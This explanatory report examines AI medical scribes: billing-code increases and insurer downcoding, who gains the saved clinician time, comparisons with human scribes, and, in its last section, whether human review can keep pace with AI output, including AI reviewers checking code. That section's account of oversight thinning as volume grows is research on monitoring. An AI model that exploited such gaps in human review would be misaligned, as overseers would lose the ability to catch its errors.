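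Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026) reports that the top tenth of hospitals accounted for most of the increase. That can be true only if those hospitals handled at least about a quarter of admissions. If all hospitals were the same size, the smaller rise at the other 90% would account for nearly three-quarters of the total increase.

The timing fits AI less well than the insurers suggest. Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022 and 2023 as a baseline from before hospitals made significant use of AI. But by the last quarter of 2023, complex admissions at the fast-growing hospitals had already reached 54.2%, and more than half of their eventual rise had taken place. The brief also cites studies that found rising severity between 2012 and 2019, when people did the coding.

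At hospitals where diagnoses of anemia after childbirth, which usually results from heavy bleeding, grew fastest, they rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity admissions. Blood transfusions there rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. At other hospitals, the diagnosis went from 7.9% to 8.2%. The analysts estimate that the extra coding cost $22 million.

Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), whose members work in hospital finance, objects that doctors treat many cases with iron or observation. "The absence of a transfusion does not invalidate the diagnosis," Stack said in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026). That is a fair criticism of using transfusions as the test, and the hospitals' low starting rate suggests they had missed some real cases.

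Better record-keeping is a less plausible explanation for the increase at one hospital system, where the diagnosis went from 2.9% of maternity admissions to 23.5% in two years. The local Blue Cross Blue Shield plan reviewed cases with an obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. The insurer chose an extreme case and did the audit itself, so the result doesn't apply to hospitals in general, but it shows that a large increase can come mostly from incorrect diagnoses.

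None of this shows that AI scribes are the cause. Hospitals also buy coding software, which searches the whole record for diagnoses they could bill and can raise a DRG tier without a recorded conversation. The claims don't show which hospitals used which product. BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* mentions one hospital whose complexity rating rose 6.7% after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9% at other hospitals in the state, but a single hospital could differ for many reasons.

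BCBSA's $2.3 billion estimate consists of about $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. BCBSA says only that this spending "may be tied to" aggressive, AI-enabled coding. HFMA presents the total as the cost over the three years of the study, and Becker's *BCBS study* explains that the figures are national projections. The published brief analyzes only inpatient claims, so it offers no support for the outpatient figure, which makes up about 70% of the total. The inpatient estimate counts the extra spending from the shift toward complex cases, whatever caused that shift.

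### Six systems over six years

Trilliant Health used claims from all kinds of insurers to study six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting AI scribes. From 2018 to 2024, the share of office visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for returning patients and by 12 to 20 points for new patients. At one system, the share for new patients reached 80%.

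Most of this period came before AI scribes were common, and Medicare changed its rules for office visits in the middle of it. The new rules moved many visits to higher codes almost immediately, as the hand surgeons' billing showed. Trilliant also had no comparison group of systems without scribes. The closest substitute is its earlier analysis of physicians' offices in general, where level 4 visits for returning patients grew from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. The measure is slightly different, but it suggests that much of the rise would have happened without scribes.

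Trilliant attributes the higher codes to scribes following billing rules more consistently than doctors, who used to bill too little. It considers fraud unlikely because so many unrelated organizations would have had to conspire. But they wouldn't need to conspire if they bought similar products and had the same incentive to accept higher codes. Language models also don't always apply billing rules correctly, as the invented findings in AI drafts show.

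Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, said in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that there was no hard evidence yet for either explanation. Oakes also said that a $100 visit might now cost $130 with no change in the treatment. Whoever pays would spend $30 more, even if $130 had been the correct price all along.

### What physicians billed at UCSF

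Holmgren and colleagues have the best evidence that scribes themselves change billing. They examined 1.2 million visits to 1,565 UCSF physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe, between January 2023 and April 2025. They used a difference-in-differences design and adjusted for factors including the length of the visit and the patient's other illnesses.

Physicians with a scribe billed 1.81 more RVUs a week (confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75) and had 0.80 more visits. UCSF gives these increases as 5.8% and 2.8%, so extra visits probably account for about half of the additional RVUs. The rest came from an average of 0.04 more RVUs per visit.

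That is a small change. A level 4 visit carries about 1.2 more total RVUs than a level 3 visit, so an increase of 0.04 would mean that one visit in 30 moved up a level, or about one in 15 if the study counted only work RVUs. Either way, the shift is smaller than at any of Trilliant's six systems, which is another reason to think scribes caused only part of the rise there.

The physicians chose whether to adopt the scribe, and those who did may also have been changing their practice in other ways. This is less of a concern because their billing hadn't been diverging from their colleagues' before they adopted it. UCSF set no extra productivity requirements, so the increase was the physicians' own response.

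The study can't show whether physicians provided more services or billed more for the same ones. Insurers did not deny a larger share of claims, but that is weak evidence that the higher bills were accurate, because insurers pay most claims for office visits without reading the note. The data also end before several insurers tightened their policies.

The Providence study covered more than 1,500 clinicians from July 2023 to March 2025. Average RVUs rose by about seven as soon as clinicians became active users, while appointments per day didn't change, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians*. The researchers think clinicians were providing more services to each patient, such as tests and referrals, but higher visit codes could also explain the increase. Because the study compared clinicians with their own past, its results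 are more likely than UCSF's to reflect other changes that happened at the same time.

Holmgren and colleagues estimate the extra revenue at $3,044 per physician a year, assuming 52 working weeks. Sellers claim larger gains. Wennberg and colleagues cite one vendor's claim of an additional $13,000 per clinician, and Dai and colleagues mention Riverside Health in Virginia, where work RVUs rose by 11%, according to a report from its supplier, Abridge. Fierce Healthcare's *Rush, McLeod Health and FMOL Health report revenue gains* describes three health systems that reported extra revenue from higher billing codes after adopting another scribe, Suki. Customers who do well are more likely to appear in such reports.

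### Sicker patients or fuller records

Hospitals and insurers agree to some extent that AI scribes lead to higher billing codes, but not necessarily that those codes are wrong. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, predicted in *Adoption of AI in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) that scribes would support higher codes, which could raise spending even if the codes were accurate. Its executive director, Caroline Pearson, later described private conversations in which investors, insurers and providers all accepted that scribes were increasing coding intensity. Her account is secondhand, but the providers' agreement is notable because they have the most reason to deny the increase.

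In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association (AHA) says claims that AI has increased coding intensity are unsubstantiated and lists other causes: an aging population, more chronic disease, new coding rules, and the move of simpler care out of hospitals. It adds that hospitals have legal and contractual duties to code correctly.

The new rules matter for office visits, and hospitals do keep the harder cases when simple ones move elsewhere. But the AHA's main evidence that patients are sicker, a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, is weaker than it looks. Hospitals calculate the index from the DRGs they bill, so it rises both when patients are sicker and when hospitals record more diagnoses for the same patients. Aging is also unlikely to explain a threefold rise in anemia among women giving birth.

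The AHA has a stronger argument when it accuses insurers of inconsistency. Some insurers that doubt hospitals' codes also argue that their own members are sicker when doing so raises the insurers' payments. The AHA cites a 2025 estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that insurers' coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans, far more than the $2.3 billion that BCBSA attributes to hospitals' AI. This weakens insurers' standing to complain but has no bearing on whether hospitals' codes are accurate.

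Hannah Neprash, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, told a conference that the truth was "probably somewhere in between" more complex care and higher spending for the same care. The UCSF results are compatible with her view. GAO considers the overall effect on spending uncertain and says that insurers, employers, patients or taxpayers could pay for any increase.

### Paying at a lower code

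Insurers are already responding, before better evidence is available. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and level 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Doctors call this downcoding. Aetna Better Health, which runs Medicaid plans, has applied similar reviews. Insurers can also audit more claims or offer lower prices when a contract comes up for renewal.

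According to the AHA, insurers often downcode without looking at the patient's record, and often reverse the decision on appeal. The AHA represents the organizations that lose money from downcoding, and they presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, so reversals don't show that most downcoding is wrong. Still, each appeal adds paperwork after the visit.

Appealing a single office visit is hardly worth the trouble. The difference between levels 3 and 4 is about $40 at Medicare prices, and a few minutes of a doctor's time plus a billing clerk's could cost that much. It is cheaper to write the first note so that nobody can question it, with a sentence on why each problem was difficult and what the doctor considered. That would be tedious by hand, but an organization with a scribe can add the request to its template once, and every later draft will include the text.

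Downcoding could therefore encourage the documentation that insurers distrust. Insurers may then need their own software to review longer notes, which would give hospitals a reason to add more. It is too early to say whether notes have grown in response. Dai and colleagues propose that insurers publish their criteria and make decisions easy to appeal. This could reduce the risk, because doctors who know what a reviewer wants have less reason to include everything.

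Across-the-board cuts would also affect doctors who don't use scribes. If scribes push up the average billing code and an insurer responds by paying 3% less for every visit, a doctor with a scribe may break even, while one without a scribe loses 3%. Small practices and clinics for poorer patients are likely to adopt scribes late, and could need them just to recover their old income. Medicare already reduces Medicare Advantage payments to offset more intensive coding, and Dai and colleagues expect those reductions to grow if AI adds more diagnoses.

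### Is it the same growth again?

The evidence that scribes raise billing is already stronger than it was for electronic records. Adler-Milstein and Jha found no extra rise in Medicare payments at hospitals that adopted electronic records, but at UCSF, billing rose more among physicians who adopted a scribe than among those who did not. The first study covered inpatient stays and the second covered office visits, so the setting may explain part of the difference.

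Any growth in notes may also be in a different section this time. Billing now rewards problems and decisions instead of lists of normal findings, so scribes are more likely to lengthen the assessment and plan. That would help the next doctor if the problems are real, but a false entry would do more harm there than in a list of normal findings, which readers tend to skip.

Finding out whether notes are growing will take longer studies. In Oregon, adjusted growth was only 2.4% a year. The Stanford study ran for 13 months, and its estimate had a margin of error of about 4% of an average note, so it could have missed a year of growth at that pace.

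## Who gets the time that is saved?

Clinicians with an AI scribe see slightly more patients than they otherwise would, and they seem to keep some of the remaining time for themselves. Their employers earn a little from the extra visits, perhaps less than the software costs. So far there is little evidence that employers have raised targets or tightened schedules because of scribes, but most scribe programs are young and few employers publish their targets.

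### Half a visit a week

The best figures on patient volume come from the same five health systems where Rotenstein and colleagues measured time savings. Access to a scribe added 0.49 visits per clinician per week (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.81), an increase of 1.7%. Clinicians who used it in at least half of their visits had about one more visit a week. Among the other adopters, the increase was 0.20 and not statistically significant.

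Weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among clinicians without a scribe. The estimate therefore reflects a smaller decline among adopters, and a manager who looked only at their totals would have seen visits fall after the scribe arrived. The raw gap between the two declines is 0.36 visits, which the study's statistical adjustments raise to 0.49.

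Half an extra visit per clinician comes to almost 890 visits a week across all 1,809 adopters, roughly the caseload of 33 more clinicians at the adopters' average.

A rough calculation suggests that the extra visits used about a third to three-fifths of the saved time. A clinician with 24 scheduled hours a week would save about 48 minutes of documentation. If appointments last half an hour, half an extra visit takes 15 minutes. Adopters also spent 6.8 hours in the record for every eight scheduled hours, so the record work for half a visit could add up to 13 minutes, depending on how much of it the clinician does during the appointment. The extra visits would then use 15 to 28 minutes. The appointment length is a guess, but the estimate would have to be far off for the extra visits to have used all the saved time.

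The clinicians who saved the most time did not always add the most visits. Primary care clinicians saved more than twice as much documentation time as those in medical specialties but added only 0.18 visits a week, which could easily be chance. The medical specialists added 0.67. Primary care adopters already saw about 36 patients a week, compared with 25 in the medical specialties, so they may have had fewer gaps in their schedules to fill. Among fully trained clinicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had the largest increase, at 1.94 visits a week. Attending physicians had an increase of 0.24, which was not statistically significant.

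None of the five systems required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that some extra visits may have gone into open slots or time outside the usual schedule. A visit in an open slot takes away a chance for the clinician to catch up, even though it doesn't lengthen the day.

The extra revenue came to $167 a month per adopter, or about $2,000 a year. The researchers calculated this by applying Medicare's 2025 prices to the office visits each clinician billed. That is about $79 for each extra visit, less than Medicare pays for a level 3 visit, so the added visits alone could account for the increase. The estimate leaves out tests and procedures, and private insurers often pay more than Medicare, so the true figure is probably higher. Holmgren and colleagues estimated that the gain at UCSF was about $3,000 a year after counting every kind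 of billed service. UCSF also supplied data to the five-system study, so the two results are not independent.

Whether the employer makes money depends on the price of the software. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* cites a study that reported $1,000 for onboarding a clinician and $1,850 a month for the software. The $167 from extra visits would cover less than a tenth of that monthly fee, and the vendor would gain far more than the health system. Prices have probably fallen since, and an employer may also save money if fewer doctors resign, but extra visits on this scale are a weak financial case for a scribe.

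### Studies that found no extra visits

In the University of Chicago pilot, Pearlman and colleagues found no significant change in the number of appointments. The median rose from 73.3 to 76.7 a month among clinicians who used the scribe and from 68.0 to 68.7 among the others. This doesn't contradict the five-system result, because a three-month study of 125 users could easily miss a 1.7% increase. The volunteers averaged about 105 appointments a month, so the increase would be fewer than two.

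The rapid review that gives the software price also describes a study of physicians in 12 specialties who used DAX, matched with similar colleagues. The DAX users' projected work RVUs for the year did not change significantly. But in a separate survey of 117 physicians, also described in the review, 58.1% agreed that a scribe had increased their productivity. They may have meant that they finished notes sooner or with less effort, which RVUs do not measure.

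Some clinicians say that scribes don't help them see more patients. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, an analysis of clinicians' comments, quotes one who said that AI "didn't make it any easier to see more patients". Several of them valued the scribe more for complete notes and for the wording that payers require.

Clinic schedules help explain this, because a couple of spare minutes between patients is too little time for an appointment. Somebody has to rebuild the schedule to combine those minutes into an appointment slot, usually weeks ahead because patients have already booked.

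Patients can also benefit without any new appointments. Tan found that doctors in Singapore made eye contact for a larger share of the consultation when they used a scribe. Consultations averaged 11.5 minutes without the scribe and 10.9 with it. Multiplying these averages by the share of eye contact gives about 8.0 and 8.4 minutes of eye contact, or roughly 24 seconds more with the scribe. Of 39 patients who answered a survey after a visit with the scribe, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. The survey was small and had no comparison group of patients seen without the scribe.

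### How pay divides the gain

Suppose a scribe saves a doctor enough time for one more level 4 visit, for which Medicare pays $135.61. The visit carries 1.92 work RVUs. The table shows who receives the money under different arrangements. It uses an invented rate of $45 per work RVU and ignores the clinic's other costs.

| Arrangement | Extra money for the doctor | Extra money for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
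| The doctor earns a fixed salary | $0 | $135.61 |
| The doctor earns $45 per work RVU | $86.40 | $49.21 |
| The doctor owns the clinic | $135.61 | (the same money) |
| The doctor earns a salary, and the clinic receives a fixed sum per patient | $0 | $0 |

A doctor on a fixed salary has no financial reason to offer an extra appointment and would do better to go home. The employer has good reason to want the appointment, so who gets the saved time depends on who controls the schedule. Many salaried doctors also have a productivity target or bonus, which puts them somewhere between the first two rows.

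A doctor paid per work RVU can keep the saved time or use it to earn more. The doctor can lose that choice if the employer later lowers the rate or raises the target, which economists call the ratchet effect and have found in factories. A doctor who owns the practice has no employer to do this, but has to pay for the software.

A clinic that receives a fixed sum per patient earns nothing from extra visits by the same patient, so it gains only if each doctor can look after more people. Saved time is therefore more likely to lead to longer patient lists than to more visits per patient, and a doctor with a longer list also receives more messages.

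Insurers and taxpayers get none of the saved time in any of these cases. They pay for the extra visit and may also pay more per visit if scribes lead to higher billing codes. To share in the gain, they would have to lower the prices they pay.

Medicare has started to do something like this, but not because of scribes. Its 2026 fee schedule introduced an "efficiency adjustment" that cut the work RVUs of most services without a set time by 2.5%, on the grounds that doctors get faster at them. The 2.5% comes from five years of an economy-wide productivity measure. Office visits, where clinicians mostly use scribes, are exempt. If Medicare extended the adjustment to them, it would pay all doctors less per visit, including those who had saved no time.

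### More appointments or an earlier evening

Who gets the saved time is a political question in the UK, where the government runs the health service and many patients struggle to get a GP appointment. England's 10 Year Health Plan, published in July 2025, relies on AI to free up clinicians' time. *How are GPs using AI?*, a report by the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, with the Royal College of General Practitioners, combined a survey of 2,108 GPs with focus groups. Policymakers hoped the saved time would go to more appointments, but GPs in the focus groups said they used it mainly to rest and to work less overtime.

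Fisher (2025) writes in *AI*, an article for GPs about the same research, that the Secretary of State expects more appointments, but doctors are going home earlier and seeing their families, which "may not be such a bad thing either."

The focus groups recorded what some GPs say they do, but didn't measure how many minutes they save or how many appointments they offer. Still, the GPs' account fits the way the UK funds general practice. A practice receives much of its income as a fixed amount for each registered patient, so an extra appointment usually brings in little or no extra income. GPs also have more say over their working day than most hospital doctors, because many are partners who own the practice.

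If GPs use the saved time to rest, patients could still get more appointments later. When a GP who would have resigned or cut their hours keeps working instead, patients gain far more than one visit a week. Nobody has yet shown that scribes have this effect. A plan that counts every saved minute as appointment time now will overestimate capacity, which is why the Nuffield Trust advises the government to set realistic ambitions.

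Patients in poorer areas may also wait longer for any benefit. In the survey, 27% of GPs in more deprived areas used AI, compared with 35% in more affluent ones.

### Have employers asked for more?

A dispute at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health organization, comes closest to a documented case. About 2,400 of its mental health professionals in Northern California went on strike for one day on March 18, 2026. In *2400 Kaiser mental health therapists to strike on Wednesday March 18* (2026), the National Union of Healthcare Workers accused Kaiser of trying to reverse scheduling rules from earlier contracts. Those rules gave therapists time to prepare for appointments and answer patients' messages.

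In Newsday, Emma Olsen, a Kaiser psychiatrist and union steward, said management also wanted to curb the time therapists spent on notes. "They're trying to take all that time away," she said, adding that managers wanted therapists to see patients "back to back to back".

Two days before the strike, Kaiser Permanente (2026) told staff that it had no plan to replace therapists with AI and that it had increased its number of licensed mental health clinicians in the region by 25% over five years. It described AI as a way to support them and to "facilitate greater access to care", which usually means more or earlier appointments.

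AI and charting time were part of the dispute, but neither side said that Kaiser wanted the time back because scribes had made notes faster. An employer can want therapists to see more patients for other reasons, such as a shortage of therapists. The dispute does show how a union can protect saved time by getting hours for notes and messages written into the contract before management fills them with appointments.

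Pressure to earn more from scribes is easier to document. Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* quotes Mac Boyter of KLAS, a health technology research firm. Boyter says executives across health systems report that their clinicians love the tools, but the executives want to "see the money". One medical information officer who had called scribes "magic" was now pushing for the software to raise billing codes. Higher codes may appeal to executives more than extra appointments because they bring in revenue without longer clinic hours or disputes with doctors.

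The lack of clear cases is only weak evidence that employers won't raise targets. Researchers mostly studied the first months after hospitals introduced a scribe, when they were still trying to persuade clinicians to use it. Rotenstein and colleagues' most reliable estimates cover only about five months, and employers usually revise contracts less often than that. An employer that budgeted for 21 patients a day instead of 20 would also have little reason to announce it.

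### An earlier test with human scribes

Hospitals tried delegating notes to human scribes long before software could write them. A scribe stands beside the doctor, or listens remotely, and writes the note for the doctor to check. The results show what can happen when doctors hand off far more clerical work than an AI scribe takes on.

The strongest study is a randomized trial in five Australian emergency departments. Walker, Ben-Meir and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of scribes on emergency medicine doctors’ productivity and patient throughput*, randomly assigned scribes to the shifts of 88 doctors. Doctors saw 1.31 patients an hour with a scribe and 1.13 without one, an increase of 15.9%. Patients' median stay in the department fell from 192 minutes to 173, but they waited just as long to see a doctor.

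The hospitals paid these doctors by the hour, not per patient, so the doctors earned nothing extra for seeing more patients. Walker and colleagues put the cost of a doctor at about US$130 an hour and of a scribe at about US$16. At those rates, a 15.9% gain in a doctor's output would be worth about US$21 an hour, more than the scribe cost. Most of the measured benefit therefore went to the hospitals and the patients. The doctors may also have spent less unpaid overtime writing notes, but the trial excluded that time.

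This result doesn't follow from the pay table above, because doctors on an hourly wage had no financial reason to speed up. But an emergency department always has another patient waiting, and its doctors are on shift until a fixed hour, so they can't easily use the saved time to go home early.

Other emergency department studies found smaller gains. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarizes a review of 20 studies of human scribes, which estimated a gain of about one patient per ten-hour shift, based on low-certainty evidence. It also describes a study of two departments where documentation fell from 44% of the shift to 28% and time with patients rose from 37% to 48%. Most of the saved time went to patients, while RVUs per hour rose by only 5.5%.

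Results from clinics depend more on what the employer required. Piersa, Laiteerapong and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of a medical scribe on clinical efficiency and quality*, explain that earlier primary care studies had required doctors with a scribe to see more patients or shorten their appointments, so those studies provide little evidence of whether doctors would choose to do so. In their own study, six Chicago physicians shared one scribe for three months and could add patients if they wished. They saw 7.4 patients per session with the scribe and 6.6 without the scribe during the same months, but the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. Six physicians are too few to rule out a modest increase.

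*Effect of a National VHA Medical Scribe Pilot on Provider Productivity* reports on a randomized pilot at the Veterans Health Administration, where doctors earn salaries. Productivity fell in both groups but fell less among doctors with scribes, a pattern also seen in the five-system study of AI scribes. Relative to the comparison group, doctors with scribes had 8.5 more visits per full-time position in cardiology and 12.5 more in orthopedics. The number of patients each doctor saw per day did not change.

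The largest study is closer to everyday American practice. UCSF's *Nation's First Large-Scale Study Evaluates Impact of Team-Based Documentation* (2024) describes an analysis of 18,265 physicians, some of whom began sharing documentation with other staff, often scribes. Among the physicians who did, weekly visits rose by 6.0% and record-keeping burden fell by 4.1%, and both effects grew over time.

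That is more than three times the 1.7% rise in visits with AI scribes. The longer follow-up may explain part of the difference, since schedules take time to change. But the helpers also did more than write notes. Walker and colleagues' scribes found old records, chased test results, booked beds and got specialists on the phone. An AI scribe that only drafts a note leaves those tasks to the doctor or a nurse. Employers also have to pay a human helper for every hour, so they have more reason to insist on extra patients.

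Human scribes can also reduce doctors' after-hours work. Rotenstein, Melnick and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Scribes and Physician Time Spent on Electronic Health Records*, studied 144 physicians whose scribes worked remotely. After-hours record work per appointment fell significantly, as did note time and total time in the record. Most careful studies of AI scribes have found a smaller change in after-hours work or none.

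### The people who used to write the notes

When a hospital replaces a human scribe with software, the hospital stops paying the scribe's wage, the scribe loses a job, and the doctor may end up with more work, as happened in the emergency department pilot that compared human scribes with software. The same software would appear to save time in a study that compared it only with unassisted doctors.

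A hospital can save money by replacing scribes with software. At about $16 an hour, a full-time scribe costs roughly $2,500 a month and can help only one doctor at a time. Software costs less, even at $1,850 a month, and the hospital no longer has to replace scribes who leave for medical school. Many American scribes are students who take the job for clinical experience before they apply, so they would lose that experience as well as the pay.

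Transcriptionists lost much of their work when doctors began typing their own notes into electronic records. AI scribes compete for what is left, because a doctor who has a letter drafted from the conversation doesn't need to dictate one.

The effect on coders is less clear. Software can do part of their job by suggesting a billing code along with the note. But somebody has to check whether the note supports the code, and insurers' audits may create more of that work. Software can also do the first check, as it did in the Wisconsin trial, so coders may increasingly handle disputed or unusual cases, and fewer people may be needed for routine ones.

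It is hard to find reliable counts of how many people in these three jobs have lost work to AI scribes. Vacancies and layoffs alone would be poor evidence, because hospitals were already outsourcing and automating clerical work.

### What happened in other offices

Denmark has some of the best data on whether workers gain pay or free time from AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed especially useful, including accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks, but no clinicians.

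A difference-in-differences study compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, chatbot use had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for those who reported large productivity gains. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, reached a similar conclusion.

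Among chatbot users, 85% said they moved the time they saved to other job tasks. Some of those tasks were new, such as checking the quality of AI output or writing rules for using AI. About 17% of users had taken on new tasks where the employer promoted chatbots, compared with about 8% where it did not. Some people who had never used a chatbot also reported new tasks, presumably because their colleagues' use of AI created work for them.

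Workers therefore did not get the gain as higher pay or shorter recorded hours. The researchers had company accounts only up to 2022, so they couldn't tell whether employers kept the gain as profit or customers got it as lower prices. The gain may also have been small after subtracting the time people spent on new tasks.

The time AI scribes save could fall within the 2% limit. A clinician with 24 scheduled hours saves about 40 minutes of total record time a week, which is 1.2% of the 57-hour average week that GAO cites. Official records also would not show the hours saved when a doctor stops writing notes at home, because those hours were never on the payroll. The Danish data end in December 2024, before AI agents could do a day's software work, so the effects may be larger now.

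Some chatbot users earned more after changing occupation. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average. People often change jobs for better pay, so AI may not explain all of the increase. Still, the difference suggests that a new employer is more likely than a current one to pay workers for a new skill. Doctors could also threaten to leave, and some in the Wisconsin trial said they would consider it if they lost their scribe.

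In an American study, *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. The pattern was stronger in competitive markets, where they argue that workers have little power to keep the gain, so it goes to firms or customers. If they are right, faster notes may lead to a longer day for a doctor whose clinic competes hard for patients.

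Exposure measures how well AI could help with an occupation's tasks, not whether a particular person uses it. Longer days in exposed jobs could therefore have other causes, such as changes in remote work. But diaries can include unpaid evening work, which Danish payroll records would miss, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

In software development, a gain from AI can disappear before it reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Much of the additional code evidently went into unreleased products or ones that few people wanted, so the benefit to customers and employers must have been much smaller than the increase in coding.

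Finished notes are also a poor measure of the care patients receive. In the five health systems, clinicians spent 10% less time on documentation but saw only 1.7% more patients, because an appointment also needs a free room, a slot in the schedule and half an hour of a clinician's full attention.

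## What follows for human oversight of AI output?

Automation frees time for supervision but also creates more output to supervise, so its effect on oversight depends on which grows faster. At a software company where the number of code changes tripled, people reviewed more changes but a smaller share of the total. The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, so reviewing a smaller share may be less dangerous than it sounds. But that measure covers only mistakes that somebody notices and reverses, and a mistake in a medical record can go unnoticed for years.

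### Thirty items in two hours

Oversight capacity is how much machine output people can check properly in the time they have. Two hours of review at 4 minutes an item covers 30 items. If output doubles to 60, reviewers must halve the time per item, leave half the items unread or find two more hours.

Automation could free those hours. Suppose the reviewer used to spend another six hours a day producing the 30 items. If software takes over production completely, the same person can review for eight hours and check 120 items, enough for a fourfold increase in output. If half of the freed time goes to new projects, the limit drops to 75 items. Few people can read carefully for eight hours, so the practical limit is probably lower.

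Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that AI output will overwhelm reviewers by its volume well before it becomes too advanced for people to understand, which is the problem that has long worried researchers who study the supervision of AI. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

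### A fast cost and a slow one

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this shortage of checking. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks. The model ranks tasks from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1) and gives each one two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

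cost to verify = w × t / S

K is computing power combined with the knowledge available to AI, w is the wage, t is how long it takes to discover a mistake, and S is the checker's experience. A firm automates a task when automating it costs less than the wage. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than its checking budget, B.

Investment can increase K quickly, but people gain experience slowly, so the cost to automate falls faster than the cost to verify, which may even rise. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the difference between the share of tasks that firms can automate and the share they can afford to verify.

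That difference can understate the problem, as they acknowledge. Suppose firms can automate 60% of tasks and afford to verify 50%, but only 30% of tasks are in both groups. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the tasks that firms could automate and not afford to verify make up 30% of the total.

The model also covers how people become good checkers. Experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, and fades at a rate d. It eventually settles at

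S = (routine work + practice) / d

Suppose juniors spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice. If AI cuts routine work to 10% of their time and practice stays the same, their experience eventually falls by 60%, and verifying a task costs two and a half times as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

Much of this result is built into the assumptions. The two cost formulas are assumed, as are the claims that experience comes from doing or practicing the work and that juniors do less routine work as AI does more. These assumptions imply that the share of tasks firms can automate approaches 100% as K grows, and that the share they can verify shrinks unless extra practice replaces the lost work. They also imply that more practice, quicker discovery of mistakes and a larger checking budget would each expand verification. The algebra shows that the argument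 is consistent, but we need evidence for the assumptions to know whether it describes the real economy.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The assumption that automation costs are falling is the easiest to accept, since AI now does work that it could not do at any price a few years ago. Total spending can still rise. At the software company, spending per code change on one AI tool rose more than tenfold in nine months as developers used it more heavily, the kind of rebound effect Jevons described.

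It is reasonable to assume that checking costs fall slowly when people do the checking, but not when software does. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past code changes with known bugs. The best model found 71.9% of the bugs at about $3 per review, while a model released five months earlier found 47.7%. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on whether AI can be trusted to check AI. Catalini and colleagues assume it mostly can't, because the checker misses the same kinds of errors as the system that did the work. They include a large penalty for this but do not estimate its size.

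The time people need to check AI's work isn't completely fixed either, because in the paper's model, experience and quicker feedback both reduce it. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes this time as "fixed by biology", but it also says AI could train experts faster than before.

As evidence for the claim about juniors, Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated where AI mainly replaced the work rather than assisting with it. This supports the idea that juniors are losing routine work, but not that they become worse checkers.

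Experiments on learning give mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial in which software engineers who used AI to learn a new programming library scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In another trial, with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that AI help impaired later unassisted work in a randomized experiment with 354 people solving fraction problems.

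AI can weaken or strengthen a learner's skills, depending on how the learner uses it. These are short-term effects, and expertise takes years to build. The loss of skill may also be milder in medicine, because a junior doctor with an AI scribe still examines patients and makes decisions. But the doctor loses practice in writing up the case, which one hospital doctor in the English pilot considered a way of thinking.

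### When code output tripled

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

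The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered about 84% by the end, up from 19%.

Human review increased, which the percentages alone don't show. The table gives the approximate results of applying them to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

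| What people did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commented on the change | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
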